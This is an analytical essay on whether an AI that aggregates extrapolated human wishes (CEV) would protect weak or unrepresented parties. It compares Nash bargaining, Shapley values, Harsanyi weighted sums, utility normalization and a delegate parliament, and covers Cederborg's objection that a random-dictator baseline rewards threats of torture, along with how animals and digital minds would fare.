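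Economists also use versions of Nash's rule that do not assume equal skill. They give each party's gain an exponent that stands for its skill or influence, and with linear utilities the parties then split the gains in proportion to those exponents. Exponents of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 would give A 0.81, B 0.16 and C 0.03. A's strength counts twice here, because it raises both what A can secure alone and A's share of the rest. Nakamura (2025), in *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives*, weakens the condition about shortened lists, which economists have long criticised, and still arrives at weighted products, with weights that come from the calculation itself.

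Nash's rule can even turn need into a disadvantage. Suppose two people are dividing one unit, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. One has linear utility. The other is so poor that the first bits matter to him far more than the later ones, and his utility is the square root of his share. Nash's rule picks the split that maximizes the product of their utilities, which gives the poor man only a third. He settles for less because he has more reason to fear ending up with nothing.

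### Shapley: payment for what each party adds

Another rule pays each party according to what it contributes. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, defines the value of a game to a player as the player's expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random. Imagine the parties entering a room one at a time, in random order. Each time somebody enters, write down how much more the people in the room can now secure together. A party's Shapley value is the average of its own entries over all possible orders:

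φᵢ = average over all orders of [v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P)]

P is the group already in the room when party i enters, and v(P) is the most that group can guarantee itself whatever everyone else does.

Assume that A and B can secure the whole unit together and that C adds nothing to any group. If A enters before B, it adds the 0.6 it could have secured alone. If A enters after B, it raises the total from the 0.1 B could have secured alone to 1, adding 0.9. The two orders occur equally often, so A's value is 0.75. B adds either 0.1 or 0.4, so its value is 0.25. A and B get the same shares under Nash's rule after they have shut C out. Here, C gets 0 even though the calculation includes it on the same terms as the others.

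Shapley's own example of unequal parties is a landlord who owns a cornfield and peasants who own no land. Suppose there are nine peasants and any one of them can bring in the whole crop. The landlord's arrival makes the harvest possible unless he enters the room first, so he gets nine tenths of the crop and each peasant gets about a ninetieth. If the harvest needs all nine peasants, each of them is as indispensable as the landlord, and all ten people get a tenth. Peasants therefore have power when labour is scarce, but if a machine can bring in the crop without them, they are all in C's position.

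A large group can have some power even if each member is dispensable. Shapley imagines eight people with one right-hand glove each and seven people with one left-hand glove each, where a pair is worth a dollar and a single glove is worth nothing. In a perfectly competitive market, the right-hand gloves would sell for nothing because there is one too many. The Shapley value gives each of their owners about 34 cents and each owner of a left-hand glove 61 cents. Shapley points out that the eight could agree that two of them will withdraw, which would leave the other side with the surplus glove. Organising helps them because they have something to withhold, but it would not help a thousand parties like C.

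An agent that can destroy value also gets a share. If C could destroy a fifth of the unit, A and B could be sure of only 0.8 without C's consent, and C's Shapley value would rise from 0 to about 0.07. This calculation assumes that carrying out a threat does almost no harm to the person who makes it. For threats that do harm that person, Shapley refers to a modified version of v that John Harsanyi devised to account for the harm.

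Real people do not always exploit weak partners as thoroughly as such models predict. Palfrey (2025) reports experiments on legislative bargaining, where a proposer needs a coalition to support a division and can in theory keep a large share by finding weak partners. As the bargaining became more complex and weak players became harder to identify, proposers moved towards equal splits, largely because the other players began to give fairness substantial weight. Greater analytic skill reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. An AI that could model everyone accurately would know who was dispensable, so weak parties could not rely on others' confusion for protection.

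### Harsanyi: a sum with open weights

Many people who imagine combining everyone's wishes have neither bargain nor contribution in mind. They think of adding the wishes up. A weighted sum does this by multiplying each party's utility by its voting weight and choosing the option with the highest total:

W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

The best known argument for this rule is a theorem in Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). Its first premise is that each person, and the group as a whole, ranks gambles consistently by the probability-weighted average utility of their possible results. Its second is that the group is indifferent between two options whenever every person is. It follows that the group's utility is a weighted sum of the individual utilities, plus a constant. Harsanyi noted that readers who distrust people's actual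 preferences could substitute fully informed ones, which are close to extrapolated volitions.

The LessWrong post on Harsanyi's theorem proves a variant in which the AI must prefer one option to another whenever everybody does. It says that readers who dislike adding up utilities had "better learn to like it", because any other rule can lead the AI to a choice that is worse for everyone. In an example from the discussion, Xavier values three outcomes, left, middle and right, at 0, 1 and 4, and Yvonne values them at 4, 1 and 0. The AI will have to choose either between left and middle or between middle and right, with equal probability. If it always protects whoever would do worst, it picks the middle both times and each person gets 1. If it adds up the utilities, it picks left in the first case and right in the second, and each person's expected value is 2.

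The theorem does not restrict the relative sizes of the weights. Weights of a third each satisfy it, and so do weights of 1, 0 and 0, which make A a dictator. One commenter on the post showed that an AI which copies one person's preferences meets the conditions, and the reply conceded that being a weighted sum "is not a strong enough requirement to rule out all bad aggregations". Harsanyi's original conditions even permit a negative weight on C's preferences, which would make the AI try to frustrate them, and he said that excluding this takes a further assumption. Mongin explains in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (2018) that all the weights must be positive under a stricter condition, which requires the AI to prefer an option whenever somebody prefers it and nobody objects, though a positive weight can still be as small as a billionth.

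Harsanyi had a separate argument for equal weights. He thought an impartial judge should choose as if he had an equal chance of being any member of society, with that member's tastes as well as circumstances. Such a judge would maximise society's average utility. *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that an assumption of equality could easily be added to the theorem, but that Harsanyi believed he did not need one. The equality comes from the equal chances in his thought experiment, which cover only members of society, so somebody has to decide beforehand whether C is a member.

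### Why a small weight can be worth nothing

Suppose the weights are 0.7 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.1 for C. If utilities are linear, the AI gives the whole unit to A instead of dividing it in those proportions. Moving a hundredth of the unit from C to A takes 0.001 from the weighted total and adds 0.007, however much each already has, so the total keeps rising until A has everything. Weights of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 would have the same result. If the weights are exactly equal, every division has the same total, so the rule doesn't select one.

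If utilities are logarithmic instead, the parties get shares equal to their weights, so even a weight of a thousandth secures a thousandth of the unit. Doubling a party's share is worth the same to it whether it starts with a thousandth or a quarter, so each extra bit matters less the more it already has. Giving a party slightly more raises the weighted total at a rate equal to its weight divided by its share. At shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, this ratio is 1 for all three parties, and the AI can't raise the total by moving anything from one to another. The AI will never leave C with nothing, because the logarithm falls without limit as the share approaches zero.

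C is protected largely because its first small gains matter so much to it. Under Nash's rule, the same trait hurt the poor man by making him eager to avoid a breakdown in the talks. Under a weighted sum it protects him, because the AI counts his need and ignores that eagerness.

The sum of the logarithms of shares is the logarithm of their product, so a weighted sum with logarithmic utilities picks the same division as a weighted Nash product in which everyone's disagreement point is zero. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) treats the ordinary sum and the Nash product as the extremes of one family of rules. In Harsanyi's sum, the logarithmic curve reflects each person's own attitude to risk, whereas the Nash product imposes it on everybody.

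People's wishes for themselves are probably closer to the logarithmic case, since a second house matters less than a first. Wishes about the world can be closer to linear. Someone who wants as many happy beings as possible, or as many paperclips, may care about the last galaxy as much as the first. If A's wishes are linear and C's are modest, C keeps something, but if both want to fill the universe in incompatible ways, the one with even slightly more weight gets everything.

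When a good can't be divided, maximizing a weighted sum gives no reason to prefer a fair lottery over simply giving the good to one agent. In an example from the discussion of Harsanyi's theorem, one agent wants at least 90% of the universe turned into paperclips and another wants the same for staples. If they fight, each has a 30% chance of winning. A coin toss would give each a 50% chance, so both prefer it to fighting. But a weighted sum can never rate a coin toss above both of its possible results. If the weights are unequal, the agent with the larger weight gets the universe, and the other is worse off than in a fight.

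### Putting utilities on one scale

A voting weight has no meaning until somebody fixes the units of utility. If you double all of C's utility numbers and halve its weight, C's preferences stay the same and the AI makes the same choices. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* gives the example of Alice, who is choosing between coffee and tea, and Bob, who is choosing between beer and vodka. Without a common scale for their utilities, it is meaningless to say that the difference between her options is twice as large as the difference between his.

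The economist Amartya Sen made a related complaint about Harsanyi's theorem. According to Mongin (1994), he wanted a justification of utilitarianism in which the weights do not depend on the utilities being added, and in particular one that makes every weight equal to 1. Mononen's *Observable Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* shows that outside expected utility theory one can often separate the weights from the utilities. That would reveal what weights a group is using, but an AI's designers would still have to decide what weights to use.

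A procedure that adds up people's utilities has to choose a scale for each person, and that choice determines how much weight each person gets. *CEV-inspired models*, a LessWrong post that offers a deliberately crude model of CEV to give people something definite to criticise, uses one of the simplest methods. It assigns each person a utility of 1 if the AI does exactly what they want and 0 if it works completely against them, then adds up everyone's scaled utilities. Although everyone gets the same scale, people whose best and worst outcomes are further apart count for less on any particular question, because their utilities are divided by that distance.

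In one commenter's example, Alice and Bob both like cookies, but Bob also hates whippings. His worst outcome is much worse than hers, so his liking for cookies counts for less on the common scale. Alice therefore gets more cookies, even if nobody ever intends to whip anyone.

Scaling could leave C with nothing. If A cannot feel pain and its worst outcome is having nothing, its utility runs from 0 to 1. C would also value the whole unit at 1 and having nothing at 0, but would put being tortured at −9. Because C's range is ten times as wide, an extra bit of the unit counts for a tenth as much in C's hands as in A's after scaling, so A would get the whole unit. C would still have a strong influence on whether it is tortured, because avoiding torture accounts for nine tenths of its scale, but its capacity to suffer would leave it with little influence over everything else. Another commenter proposed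 removing the options that nobody wants before scaling, so that the possibility of torture would not affect how the unit is divided.

Scaling by range can also favour the weak, because it favours people with small, achievable wishes. If C wants only a hundredth of the unit and has no use for more, that hundredth takes C from 0 to 1 on the common scale, while A would gain only 0.01 from it. The AI will therefore satisfy C before it gives anything to A.

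Another approach equalises the variance of people's utilities, meaning how widely they spread around their average across the options. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* argues that this is the most plausible way of giving everyone an equal say. Equalising variance reduces the influence of people who exaggerate by rating everything either perfect or terrible, since that increases their variance. It gives more influence to people who care about only a few things. For example, suppose A likes five of ten equally likely options and dislikes the other five, while C objects only to the one in which others harm it. After scaling, the difference between a good and a bad option is about 1.7 times as large for C as for A.

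C's advantage depends on the list of options. If somebody adds ways of harming C until half the options harm it, the advantage disappears, although nothing about C has changed. Variance also depends on the probability of each option, which someone has to supply. *Best utility normalisation method to date?* runs into a similar difficulty with a scale based on the distance between the best policy for a person and a random policy, because it isn't clear what a random policy is.

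*Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) describes another method, in which each voter has a total utility of 1 to spread over the alternatives, and compares this to having one vote. It also warns that without a common scale, a plain sum favours whoever has the most magnified utilities. Some scale must therefore be chosen, and nobody has found one that is clearly right. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* describes a search for a principled way to scale each person's utility separately, and says that the work failed in a certain sense. A commenter on the Harsanyi post, who held that no objective definition of an unbiased scale exists, observed that people who want more influence could insist on a scale that favours them.

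People could also gain influence by changing their own wishes. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* notes that every method of combining utility functions is open to lying if it avoids dictatorship and never picks an option that is worse for everybody. Under range scaling, for example, you gain by becoming indifferent among the very good outcomes and among the very bad ones, because the differences you expect to matter then take up more of your scale. An AI that reads minds would catch a simple lie but might accept a sincere change of preferences. A participant in the discussion of *CEV-inspired models* asked whether his children should benefit if he genetically altered their utility functions before birth. People who know the method in advance and have the means to prepare for it have an advantage over a tribe that has never heard of AI.

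### Should wealth count?

Equal scaling was meant to keep power out of the calculation. Another commenter on *CEV-inspired models* mentioned that one could instead combine people's wishes by simulating a bargain among them, but objected that this would favour the rich and powerful. Someone else wasn't sure that this was a fault. He argued that a rich person may have become rich by putting off consumption, which let others invest the money, and that such people perhaps deserve a return. He didn't insist on this, but he doubted that wealth belongs with race and eye colour among the things that obviously should not influence CEV.

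His opponent replied that people also become rich by inheriting money, winning a lottery or robbing someone, and that bargaining power doesn't distinguish between these sources of wealth. A defender of the rich answered that people who can't put off consumption soon spend their money, however they got it. One reader offered Jefri Bolkiah, a prince of Brunei famous for his extravagance, as a counterexample. Another pointed out that the poor have to wait far more. A very poor person might have to go without what he wants 80% of the time and a sufficiently rich one only 10%, so a rule that rewarded patience would on average favour the poor.

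The objectors have the stronger argument. Even if saving deserves a return, it is hard to see why that return should be a larger say over everyone's future and not just more goods. A's share under Nash's rule also doesn't depend on how A got the 0.6, so A would receive the same 0.7 if A had stolen the 0.6 from C. Infants and animals can't save, so they could never earn influence this way.

One participant asked whether the rich and powerful weren't also the people most likely to fund the research. If so, A would be like the investor who might prefer a race to an equal vote. A can get 0.6 by refusing to take part, but bargaining as though nobody had anything to fall back on would give each party only a third.

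The wealth a superintelligence might create would weaken A's reason to refuse. Suppose the three could divide ten units if they cooperated, but still only secure 0.6, 0.1 and 0 separately. Nash's rule would then give them nearly equal shares of 3.7, 3.2 and 3.1, and even a plain division into thirds would leave A far better off than refusing. C would still get nothing under the Shapley value if A and B could produce all ten units without C. If A could build the AI by itself and secure nine of the ten units alone, Nash's rule would give A 9.3, B 0.4 and C 0.3.

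## Does a parliament of extrapolated delegates protect the weak?

Delegates who negotiate for individual people seem to protect small groups better than a formula does, because the delegates can give way on most questions and hold out on the few that matter to those groups. The parliamentary model that Yudkowsky borrowed for CEV uses such delegates, but, as Cederborg objected, its random-dictator baseline also rewards people for wanting to hurt others.

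### Negotiating as if by lot

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the model in *Moral uncertainty* (2009) for a different problem, how a person should act when she doesn't know which moral theory is true. She imagines a parliament to which each theory sends delegates in proportion to how probable she thinks it is. The delegates bargain and vote, and she does what they decide. Total utilitarianism, for example, tells her to maximise the sum of happiness. If she gives it a 10% probability and egoism 90%, she will live mostly for herself but might donate part of her income to research on threats to humanity's survival. The utilitarian delegates win this concession by giving up influence over questions they care about less.

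If the delegates knew that the option with the most votes would win, the egoist majority would have no reason to concede anything. Bostrom therefore has the delegates believe that the parliament will choose by lot, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes. The egoists then think the utilitarians' votes have a 10% chance of deciding the matter, so they have a reason to bargain. In fact, the option with the most votes always wins. Bostrom called the model a kind of metaphor and didn't claim it was exactly right.

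Newberry and Ord developed the idea in more detail in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2021). Each delegate has one vote on each motion. Before voting, delegates can trade a vote on one motion for a vote on another, suggest new options, or agree to back a compromise. In their example, Kira has to choose between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. Of her 100 delegates, 40 care only about human welfare, 30 also care about pigs but not clams, 10 care about all animals, and 20 hold that eating pork is always wrong. The linguine could win a straight vote with the support of the 30 who care about pigs but not clams and the 20 who oppose eating pork. Newberry and Ord expect the lottery to produce the curry instead, because no delegate strongly objects to it and many strongly object to the other dishes.

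So the ten delegates who speak for clams would get their way. But the 40 human-welfare delegates like the curry least, and they could keep what they believe is a 40% chance of pork pie by refusing to deal. They would presumably want something on another motion in return for supporting the curry. A small group in this parliament does best when many decisions are open at once and it cares about only a few of them.

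Newberry and Ord don't like the name "random dictator" for this kind of vote, since delegates may vote for a compromise after bargaining. If the bargaining fails, though, each delegate votes for its own favourite, and drawing a ballot amounts to picking a dictator. The delegates compare every offer with this random-dictator baseline.

The lottery was meant to prevent what Newberry and Ord call the tyranny of the majority. Without it, a bloc with 51% of the delegates could do whatever it liked to the other 49%. The minority might try to win over some of the bloc's members, but members who firmly agree with each other have no reason to trade their votes.

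Under CEV, the delegates would represent people instead of moral theories, so they might want different things. A person can hate someone enough to want whatever that person values to be as scarce as possible, whereas hardly any moral theory implies this about what a rival theory counts as valuable.

### What a small group can extract

Cederborg (2023), in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, described what happens when some members want others to suffer for its own sake. A reviewer of his post remarked that the problem would also arise with five people, some cake and some spanking. Suppose four of the five want cake for everyone, which is worth 1 to each of them, and the fifth wants to spank the other four, which is worth −10 to each of them. If a lottery picks one of the five to decide, the expected value for each of the four is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−10) = −1.2. The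 four would do better to give the fifth all the cake in exchange for no spanking, which would leave each of them with 0.

In his 2023 note on Arbital, Yudkowsky restated the problem for the whole future. He imagines that 1% of the population are trolls who would like to create a hell for everyone else. They sincerely want this and are not bluffing to get a better deal. Hell is 100 times as bad for the others as heaven is good, compared with getting nothing. If heaven is worth 1 to each of the other 99%, the lottery is worth

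0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = 0.99 − 1 = −0.01

Getting nothing is worth 0, which is slightly better, so the 99% would let the trolls have the entire future in exchange for a promise not to create hell.

More generally, if the trolls are a fraction p of the population and hell is h times as bad as heaven is good, the lottery is worth (1 − p) − p × h to everyone else. This is negative when p exceeds 1/(1 + h). At h = 100, trolls making up 0.1% of the population can't demand everything, but the others would still give up about a tenth of the future, a hundred times the trolls' share of the population. If hell is a million times as bad as heaven is good, about 8,000 people out of eight billion could demand it all.

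These are the largest concessions the others would accept. What the trolls would get depends on how well each side bargains, which the parliamentary model doesn't specify. Nash's rule gives one possible answer. The figures below assume that the trolls are 1% of the population, would enjoy a harmless use of the whole future as much as they would enjoy hell, and don't care about anyone else's heaven.

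| How many times as bad hell is as heaven is good | Value of the lottery to the other 99% | Most they would give up | Trolls' share under Nash's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.89 | 11% | 1.1% |
| 100 | −0.01 | everything | 2% |
| 1,000 | −9.01 | everything | 11% |
| 10,000 | −99.01 | everything | everything |

With Yudkowsky's numbers, a fairly even-handed bargain would give the trolls a share of the future twice as large as their share of the population, rather than all of it. But their share grows as what they want gets crueler, and a superintelligence could presumably devise something very cruel.

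Unlike these trolls, Cederborg's fanatics won't settle for something harmless. They think everyone else is a heretic and want the AI to hurt heretics as much as possible, but they would give up a small chance of this maximum punishment for a large chance of a lesser one. If the maximum is worth −1,000,000 to a heretic and the lesser punishment −1,000, a 1% chance of the maximum makes the lottery worth about −10,000. The heretics are 99% of the population and dread the lesser punishment, but their delegates will vote for it because it is the best outcome they can get.

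A lesser punishment only has to be less bad than the worst one the AI could think of. In Cederborg's example, an AI creates 10¹⁵ new minds for each heretic, designs them so that the heretic cares about them as much as possible, and torments them for 10¹⁵ subjective years. He argues that the heretics would still agree to this, because a clever enough AI could invent something far worse.

The heretics accept a punishment to avoid a lottery that would never have taken place. The parliament counts votes in the ordinary way, so the fanatics would have lost with their 1%.

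Every person in these examples has one delegate with one vote. The votes don't protect people equally, because harming someone can take far fewer resources than benefiting them. Yudkowsky calls this negative skew, meaning that an enemy can do you 100 units of harm with the resources a friend would need to do you one unit of good. Members therefore gain influence according to how much the others would fear them as dictator. Two hundred sadists could extract a great deal. A tribe of 200 that would only ask to be left alone frightens nobody, so the others have little reason to offer it more than that.

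Newberry and Ord thought that their parliament would resist fanaticism, because a theory can't gain influence just by treating more decisions as high-stakes. That reason is correct, but the trolls gain influence in a different way, by raising everyone else's stakes.

Newberry and Ord also wanted common sense to limit which motions reach the parliament, which would probably exclude hell. Cederborg instead has the delegates vote once, on what kind of AI should take over, because separate votes can produce a cycle. If a third of the delegates rank three options A, B, C, another third B, C, A and the rest C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. A single large decision avoids the cycle and gives small groups the most to trade with, but it also puts every possible outcome on the ballot, including hell.

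### Would anyone still want this after reflection?

Cederborg assumes that some members still want eternal torment after extrapolation, because he is testing how the parliament handles such a wish. In practice, extrapolation might leave no such fanatics. People who demand eternal torment may believe in a god who requires it, or may never have pictured what it would involve, and they might drop the demand once these errors were corrected.

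There is some reason to take the assumption seriously. On the Effective Altruism Forum, Althaus distinguishes sadists, who enjoy hurting people, from fanatics, who may think it morally good to inflict extreme suffering on wrongdoers and may count everyone outside their ideology as one. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* identifies fanatical ideologies as a major driver of eight of the ten greatest atrocities since 1800. It also describes fanatics as morally certain and warns about their terminal preferences, meaning what they want as an end in itself. If a wish to punish is terminal, correcting the fanatic's beliefs may not remove it. But this evidence concerns people who had no chance to reflect under good conditions, and nobody can yet run an extrapolation to find out what they would want if they had.

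The worse hell can be compared with heaven, the fewer trolls are needed to demand everything, so their rarity protects others less than it seems to. If future minds could feel joy as intense as their worst pain, h would be close to 1 and trolls would have to make up about half the population. Cederborg's example is meant to avoid this limit by having people hurt through whatever they care about most, so being hard to hurt directly would not be enough to protect them.

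There may also be a limit to how bad any outcome can be for a person. If the lesser punishment were worth −1,000 and the maximum only −1,100, the lottery would be worth about −10, and the heretics would refuse the lesser punishment. They would still give up the whole future to avoid the lottery, so the limit might spare them torture but not the loss of their heaven.

Yudkowsky didn't dispute the objection on any of these grounds and called it more than enough reason not to use the random-dictator baseline. He added that anyone who couldn't reliably notice the problem, possibly including himself, wasn't smart enough to implement CEV. The flaw went unnoticed for a long time. Bostrom's post dates from 2009, and Cederborg dates the Arbital version to 2016.

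Cederborg has since argued that the proposal is only one of many bad goals that someone might successfully build into an AI, though he thinks pointing out this flaw has made people less likely to build this one. In September 2024, Cederborg and Chi complained in *The case for more Alignment Target Analysis (ATA)* that no research project was dedicated to examining such goals before anyone tries to build them. Chi, who mainly helped clarify the text, said she disagreed with some of the details. The reviewer who suggested the cake example liked this later work but doubted that a real superintelligence's final values would be nearly as tidy as a parliament.

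### Ignoring hostile wishes

Cederborg proposes limiting which wishes delegates may bring to the parliament. The AI should ignore a preference about any member of the base, say Steve, unless it counts as concern for Steve's well-being or Steve would approve of the AI counting it. A wish to torture Steve fails both conditions, so a fanatic's delegate can no longer use it as a threat. In Yudkowsky's example, if the trolls' remaining wishes would leave the other 99% with nothing but wouldn't harm them further, the lottery is worth 0.99 to that 99% instead of −0.01.

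Cederborg doesn't define "about". He says the rule points to a large space of possible designs, and that nearly any common-sense reading of it would remove the threat of maximum punishment. One way to make "about" precise is to compare two worlds that differ only in what happens to Steve. Anyone who prefers one to the other has a preference about Steve. By this test, a fanatic who prefers the world in which Steve suffers has a preference about Steve, even if he claims that his wish is about the AI, on the grounds that a just AI would never let heretics go free.

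The test doesn't catch people who harm Steve without caring what happens to him. Someone might want all available matter, including Steve's body, turned into temples. Yudkowsky's description of the dangerous members includes people like this, who want things that happen to be terrible for others, as well as people who want the opposite of whatever others want. If 1% of members would do something worth −100 to everybody else as a side effect, the lottery's expected value is back at −0.01. Weak groups may have more to fear from such people than from fanatics. Uncontacted tribes, for example, have often suffered because outsiders wanted their land, and those outsiders need not have had any wishes about the tribes themselves.

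The rule could also exclude wishes that most people would want to count. For example, "I don't want Steve in my house" is about Steve, isn't concern for him, and may not have his approval, so the AI could count it only by treating it as a wish about the speaker's own home. Similarly, if people want to lock up a murderer, the AI could count their concern for his possible victims but would have to ignore the belief that he deserves to suffer. Some people would welcome this, while others would say that the designers had settled an old dispute about punishment without telling anyone.

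A poor woman might think that a billionaire should own less. Under a strict reading of the rule, the AI would ignore her wish because it is about him, doesn't come from concern for him, and probably wouldn't have his approval. The AI would still count her view that she should own more. A designer would need to ensure that the rule, which is meant to protect people from torture, did not also protect large fortunes from everyone else's objections.

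Someone also has to decide what counts as concern for a person's well-being. An inquisitor may hurt a heretic to save the heretic's soul. With better information, the inquisitor might stop believing in souls but still hold that a life without the right faith goes badly, however pleasant it is. For an infant, the clause about well-being matters more than the one about approval. The parents' wishes for their baby would count as concern, but the baby's approval would depend on an extrapolation that Yudkowsky himself distrusts.

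Cederborg argues more broadly that with any AI that does what a group wants, billions of other people control which preferences about Steve the AI adopts, so Steve has good reason to oppose it. He thinks this applies to every version of CEV, and that an AI with his rule would no longer do what a group wants. He returned to the argument in a January 2025 post, describing the problem in the title as one shared by many different alignment targets, meaning the goals that designers might give an AI.

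Cederborg's argument shows that Steve has no guarantee against harm, but it doesn't show that harm is likely. Under Yudkowsky's original coherence rules, strong opposition from 99% of humanity would stop a hell that 1% wanted. Those rules would protect Steve much less if he were in the 1% and nearly everyone else wanted to hurt him. For an AI that respects individual rights, it matters more whether a majority could later remove those rights than whether the AI still "does what a group wants", since countries with bills of rights are also groups. Cederborg's rule would be the kind of right that Yudkowsky refused to write into the initial dynamic, though it is narrower than most and everyone inside the base would have it.

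### Victims outside the base

The rule covers only individuals from whom the AI takes its goals. In a human-only CEV, it would not cover a cow, or a mind that the AI creates after the vote. This leaves a gap in Cederborg's own example, in which the AI hurts heretics by tormenting new minds that they love. If a fanatic wants those minds to suffer in order to hurt Steve, the AI could ignore that wish because it is about Steve. If the fanatic would want them to suffer even if Steve had never existed, the wish isn't about anyone the rule covers, so the rule doesn't apply.

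He could then still extract concessions from members who care about the victims. If most people value the prospect of billions of tormented digital minds at −100, and 1% would create them if chosen as dictator, the lottery is worth −0.01 to most people, just as it was when they themselves were the potential victims. Members who cared less would have less to lose, so those who cared most about the beings outside the base would make the largest concessions.

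A designer could extend the rule to every being that can suffer. The AI would then ignore any wish about a cow unless the wish showed concern for the cow or the cow would approve of it. Since the AI couldn't easily tell what a cow would approve of, it could assume that the cow would refuse. This would protect the cow from malice without giving it a vote, so it would avoid the risk Yudkowsky fears, that animals' extrapolated wishes might be very strange. It would not stop people from harming cows for cheap beef unless the designer also made the rule treat harm caused as a side effect like harm wanted for its own sake.

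### Other baselines and Harsanyi's exclusion

Changing the disagreement point can remove the reward for cruelty without anyone having to sort wishes. If the AI does nothing when the delegates fail to agree, and everyone values that outcome at 0, Nash's rule gives the trolls 1% of the future however terrible their hell would be. Like everyone else, they can still withhold agreement, and a stubborn troll might ask for more than 1%, but he could no longer frighten people into giving it to him. It is hard to define "nothing", though, because a world in which the AI does nothing still has armies and prisons, so the existing balance of power would replace the lottery as the disagreement point.

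A designer could also keep the lottery but forbid the winner from leaving anyone worse off than some minimum. If nobody can fall below 0, the lottery is worth at least 0.99 to the 99%, whether the danger comes from the fanatic's hatred or the temple-builder's indifference. But someone has to set the minimum for each person and decide who is entitled to one.

A weighted sum has no disagreement point, so nobody can threaten to make the lottery worse. If one troll and 99 other people have equal weight, heaven scores 99 and hell scores about −9,900, even if the troll's pleasure counts as 1, so the AI chooses heaven. But the sum can favor hurting one person when many people want to. If 1,000 sadists would each gain 1 from torturing a victim who would lose 100, torture scores 900 more than leaving the victim alone. Weak beings are more likely to face this situation, as in Yudkowsky's scenario in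 which 90% of humanity is content to hurt artificial people.

John Harsanyi, whose theorem supports the weighted sum, argued in a 1977 essay that a utilitarian should leave clearly antisocial preferences, such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice, out of the sum altogether. He based utilitarianism on goodwill towards other people, and thought that goodwill towards a sadist doesn't oblige anyone to help him hurt somebody else. In Harsanyi's view, the sadist stays in the moral community and his other preferences still count.

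Harsanyi's exclusion depends on the motive behind a wish, whereas Cederborg's depends on whom the wish is about and whether that person approves. Harsanyi's version extends more easily to victims outside the base, such as cows, because it excludes sadistic wishes whoever the victim is. But it requires the AI to judge motives, which can be mixed. A poor man's anger at a landlord may contain both envy and a fair complaint, and whoever defines the excluded motives decides how much of that anger counts. Neither rule addresses people who cause harm through indifference. The contributors' check on Arbital handles them better, since its second round would screen out indifference as well as malice.

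The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin worried more generally about counting external preferences, his term for preferences about what other people should get. An AI that ignored all such preferences would not need to distinguish malice from concern, and fanatics could not use the suffering of others as a threat. But it would also ignore people's wish that cows be treated well, and if the procedure extrapolates only human values, cows' interests can count only through such wishes.

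## How much can those without a vote get through those who care about them?

If an AI extrapolates only human values, cows can benefit only through humans who care about them. People not yet born are in a similar position. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) notes that an AI aligned with human preferences can show concern for future people if the present generation cares about them or has a stake in their welfare. Future people should do fairly well by that standard, since many of us want descendants, or at least someone to continue our work. It is less clear who has a stake in the welfare of a hen, or of a computer program that might feel pain.

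### A few people who care a great deal

Yudkowsky hopes that a few people who care strongly could protect animals under CEV, since most others would gain little from hurting them. If the AI adds up utilities, this works only when the others gain less in total than those few lose. Suppose that 5 people out of 100 care about animals, and each loses 5 units of utility if a way of farming that hurts animals continues, for a total of 25. If each of the other 95 gains 0.1 from it, perhaps because the meat tastes slightly better, their gains total 9.5 and the AI will stop the practice. If each gains 1, their gains total 95 and the practice continues. The two sides balance when the gain is about 0.26 per person. A majority vote would let the practice continue in both cases.

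These totals leave out the animals' own suffering. If farmers switched to a method that hurt twice as much, the AI would count the difference only to the extent that the 5 carers minded it more. This is a particular problem for practices that can grow. Suppose a business that hurts digital minds becomes ten times as large, and its customers' gains rise from 0.1 to 1 each. The AI would then stop it only if the carers' total loss rose almost fourfold, from 25 to more than 95. But someone already upset about a million victims may not be four times as upset about ten million. The independent researcher Adrià Moret, in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, argues that copying digital minds would probably take far fewer resources than raising humans does, so the number of victims could grow quickly.

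Carers also have to know that there is a victim. An AI might build small programs inside itself to supervise its other processes, and Moret thinks some of these could suffer without anyone intending it. Extrapolation should help, because the extrapolated carers would know whatever the AI knew, but it would not help if the AI couldn't tell whether a program was suffering.

### Who pays for the protection?

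In the example, the people who care about the animals get them protected without giving anything up, because the AI adds those people's loss to the total. Under a bargaining rule, they would have to give the other 95 something in return for the animals' safety.

Suppose the AI uses Nash's rule, people can compensate one another freely, and the practice will continue if the talks fail. If it stops, the 95 lose a total of 9.5 and the carers gain a total of 25, so a deal produces a net gain of 15.5. Nash's rule divides this equally among all 100 people, so each gains 0.155. The deal protects the animals, but each carer has to hand over about 4.85 of the 5 units she gains from ending the practice.

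If the practice needs everyone's consent to continue, the carers can stop it by refusing, without giving the others anything in return. They might consent, though, if the others had more to gain. If each of the 95 gained 1 unit, the practice would produce a net gain of 70 units, and under Nash's rule the 95 would transfer 5.7 units to each carer in return for consent. A sincere carer would presumably want this compensation to take the form of help for other animals, but the animals on these farms would still suffer.

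A weighted sum can also disadvantage people who care about those without a vote, depending on how it scales wishes. If the AI scales each person's wishes from 0 to 1, someone whose concern for animals takes up half of her range has only half left for everything else she wants. She will have less say over her own life and her town than a neighbour who has never thought about animals. If she also worries about digital minds and uncontacted tribes, she will have even less.

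An activist may well feel this is unfair to her. If hurting animals is wrong, people ought to stop without being paid, just as nobody expects to be paid for not robbing a neighbour.

Yudkowsky thinks it fair that someone who cares about animals should have to give something up to protect them. He assumes that a determined minority will succeed in protecting animals even if the rest of humanity doesn't care, so for him the only question is what that minority must give up.

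His answer rebuts an activist who just wants her own opinion written into the AI, since everyone else could ask for the same thing. But letting a practice continue until someone pays to stop it favours the people who don't care about animals, because they get what they want without paying. Forbidding the practice until its supporters buy permission would favour the activist in the same way. Programmers who want to be fair to both sides still have to choose one of these starting points.

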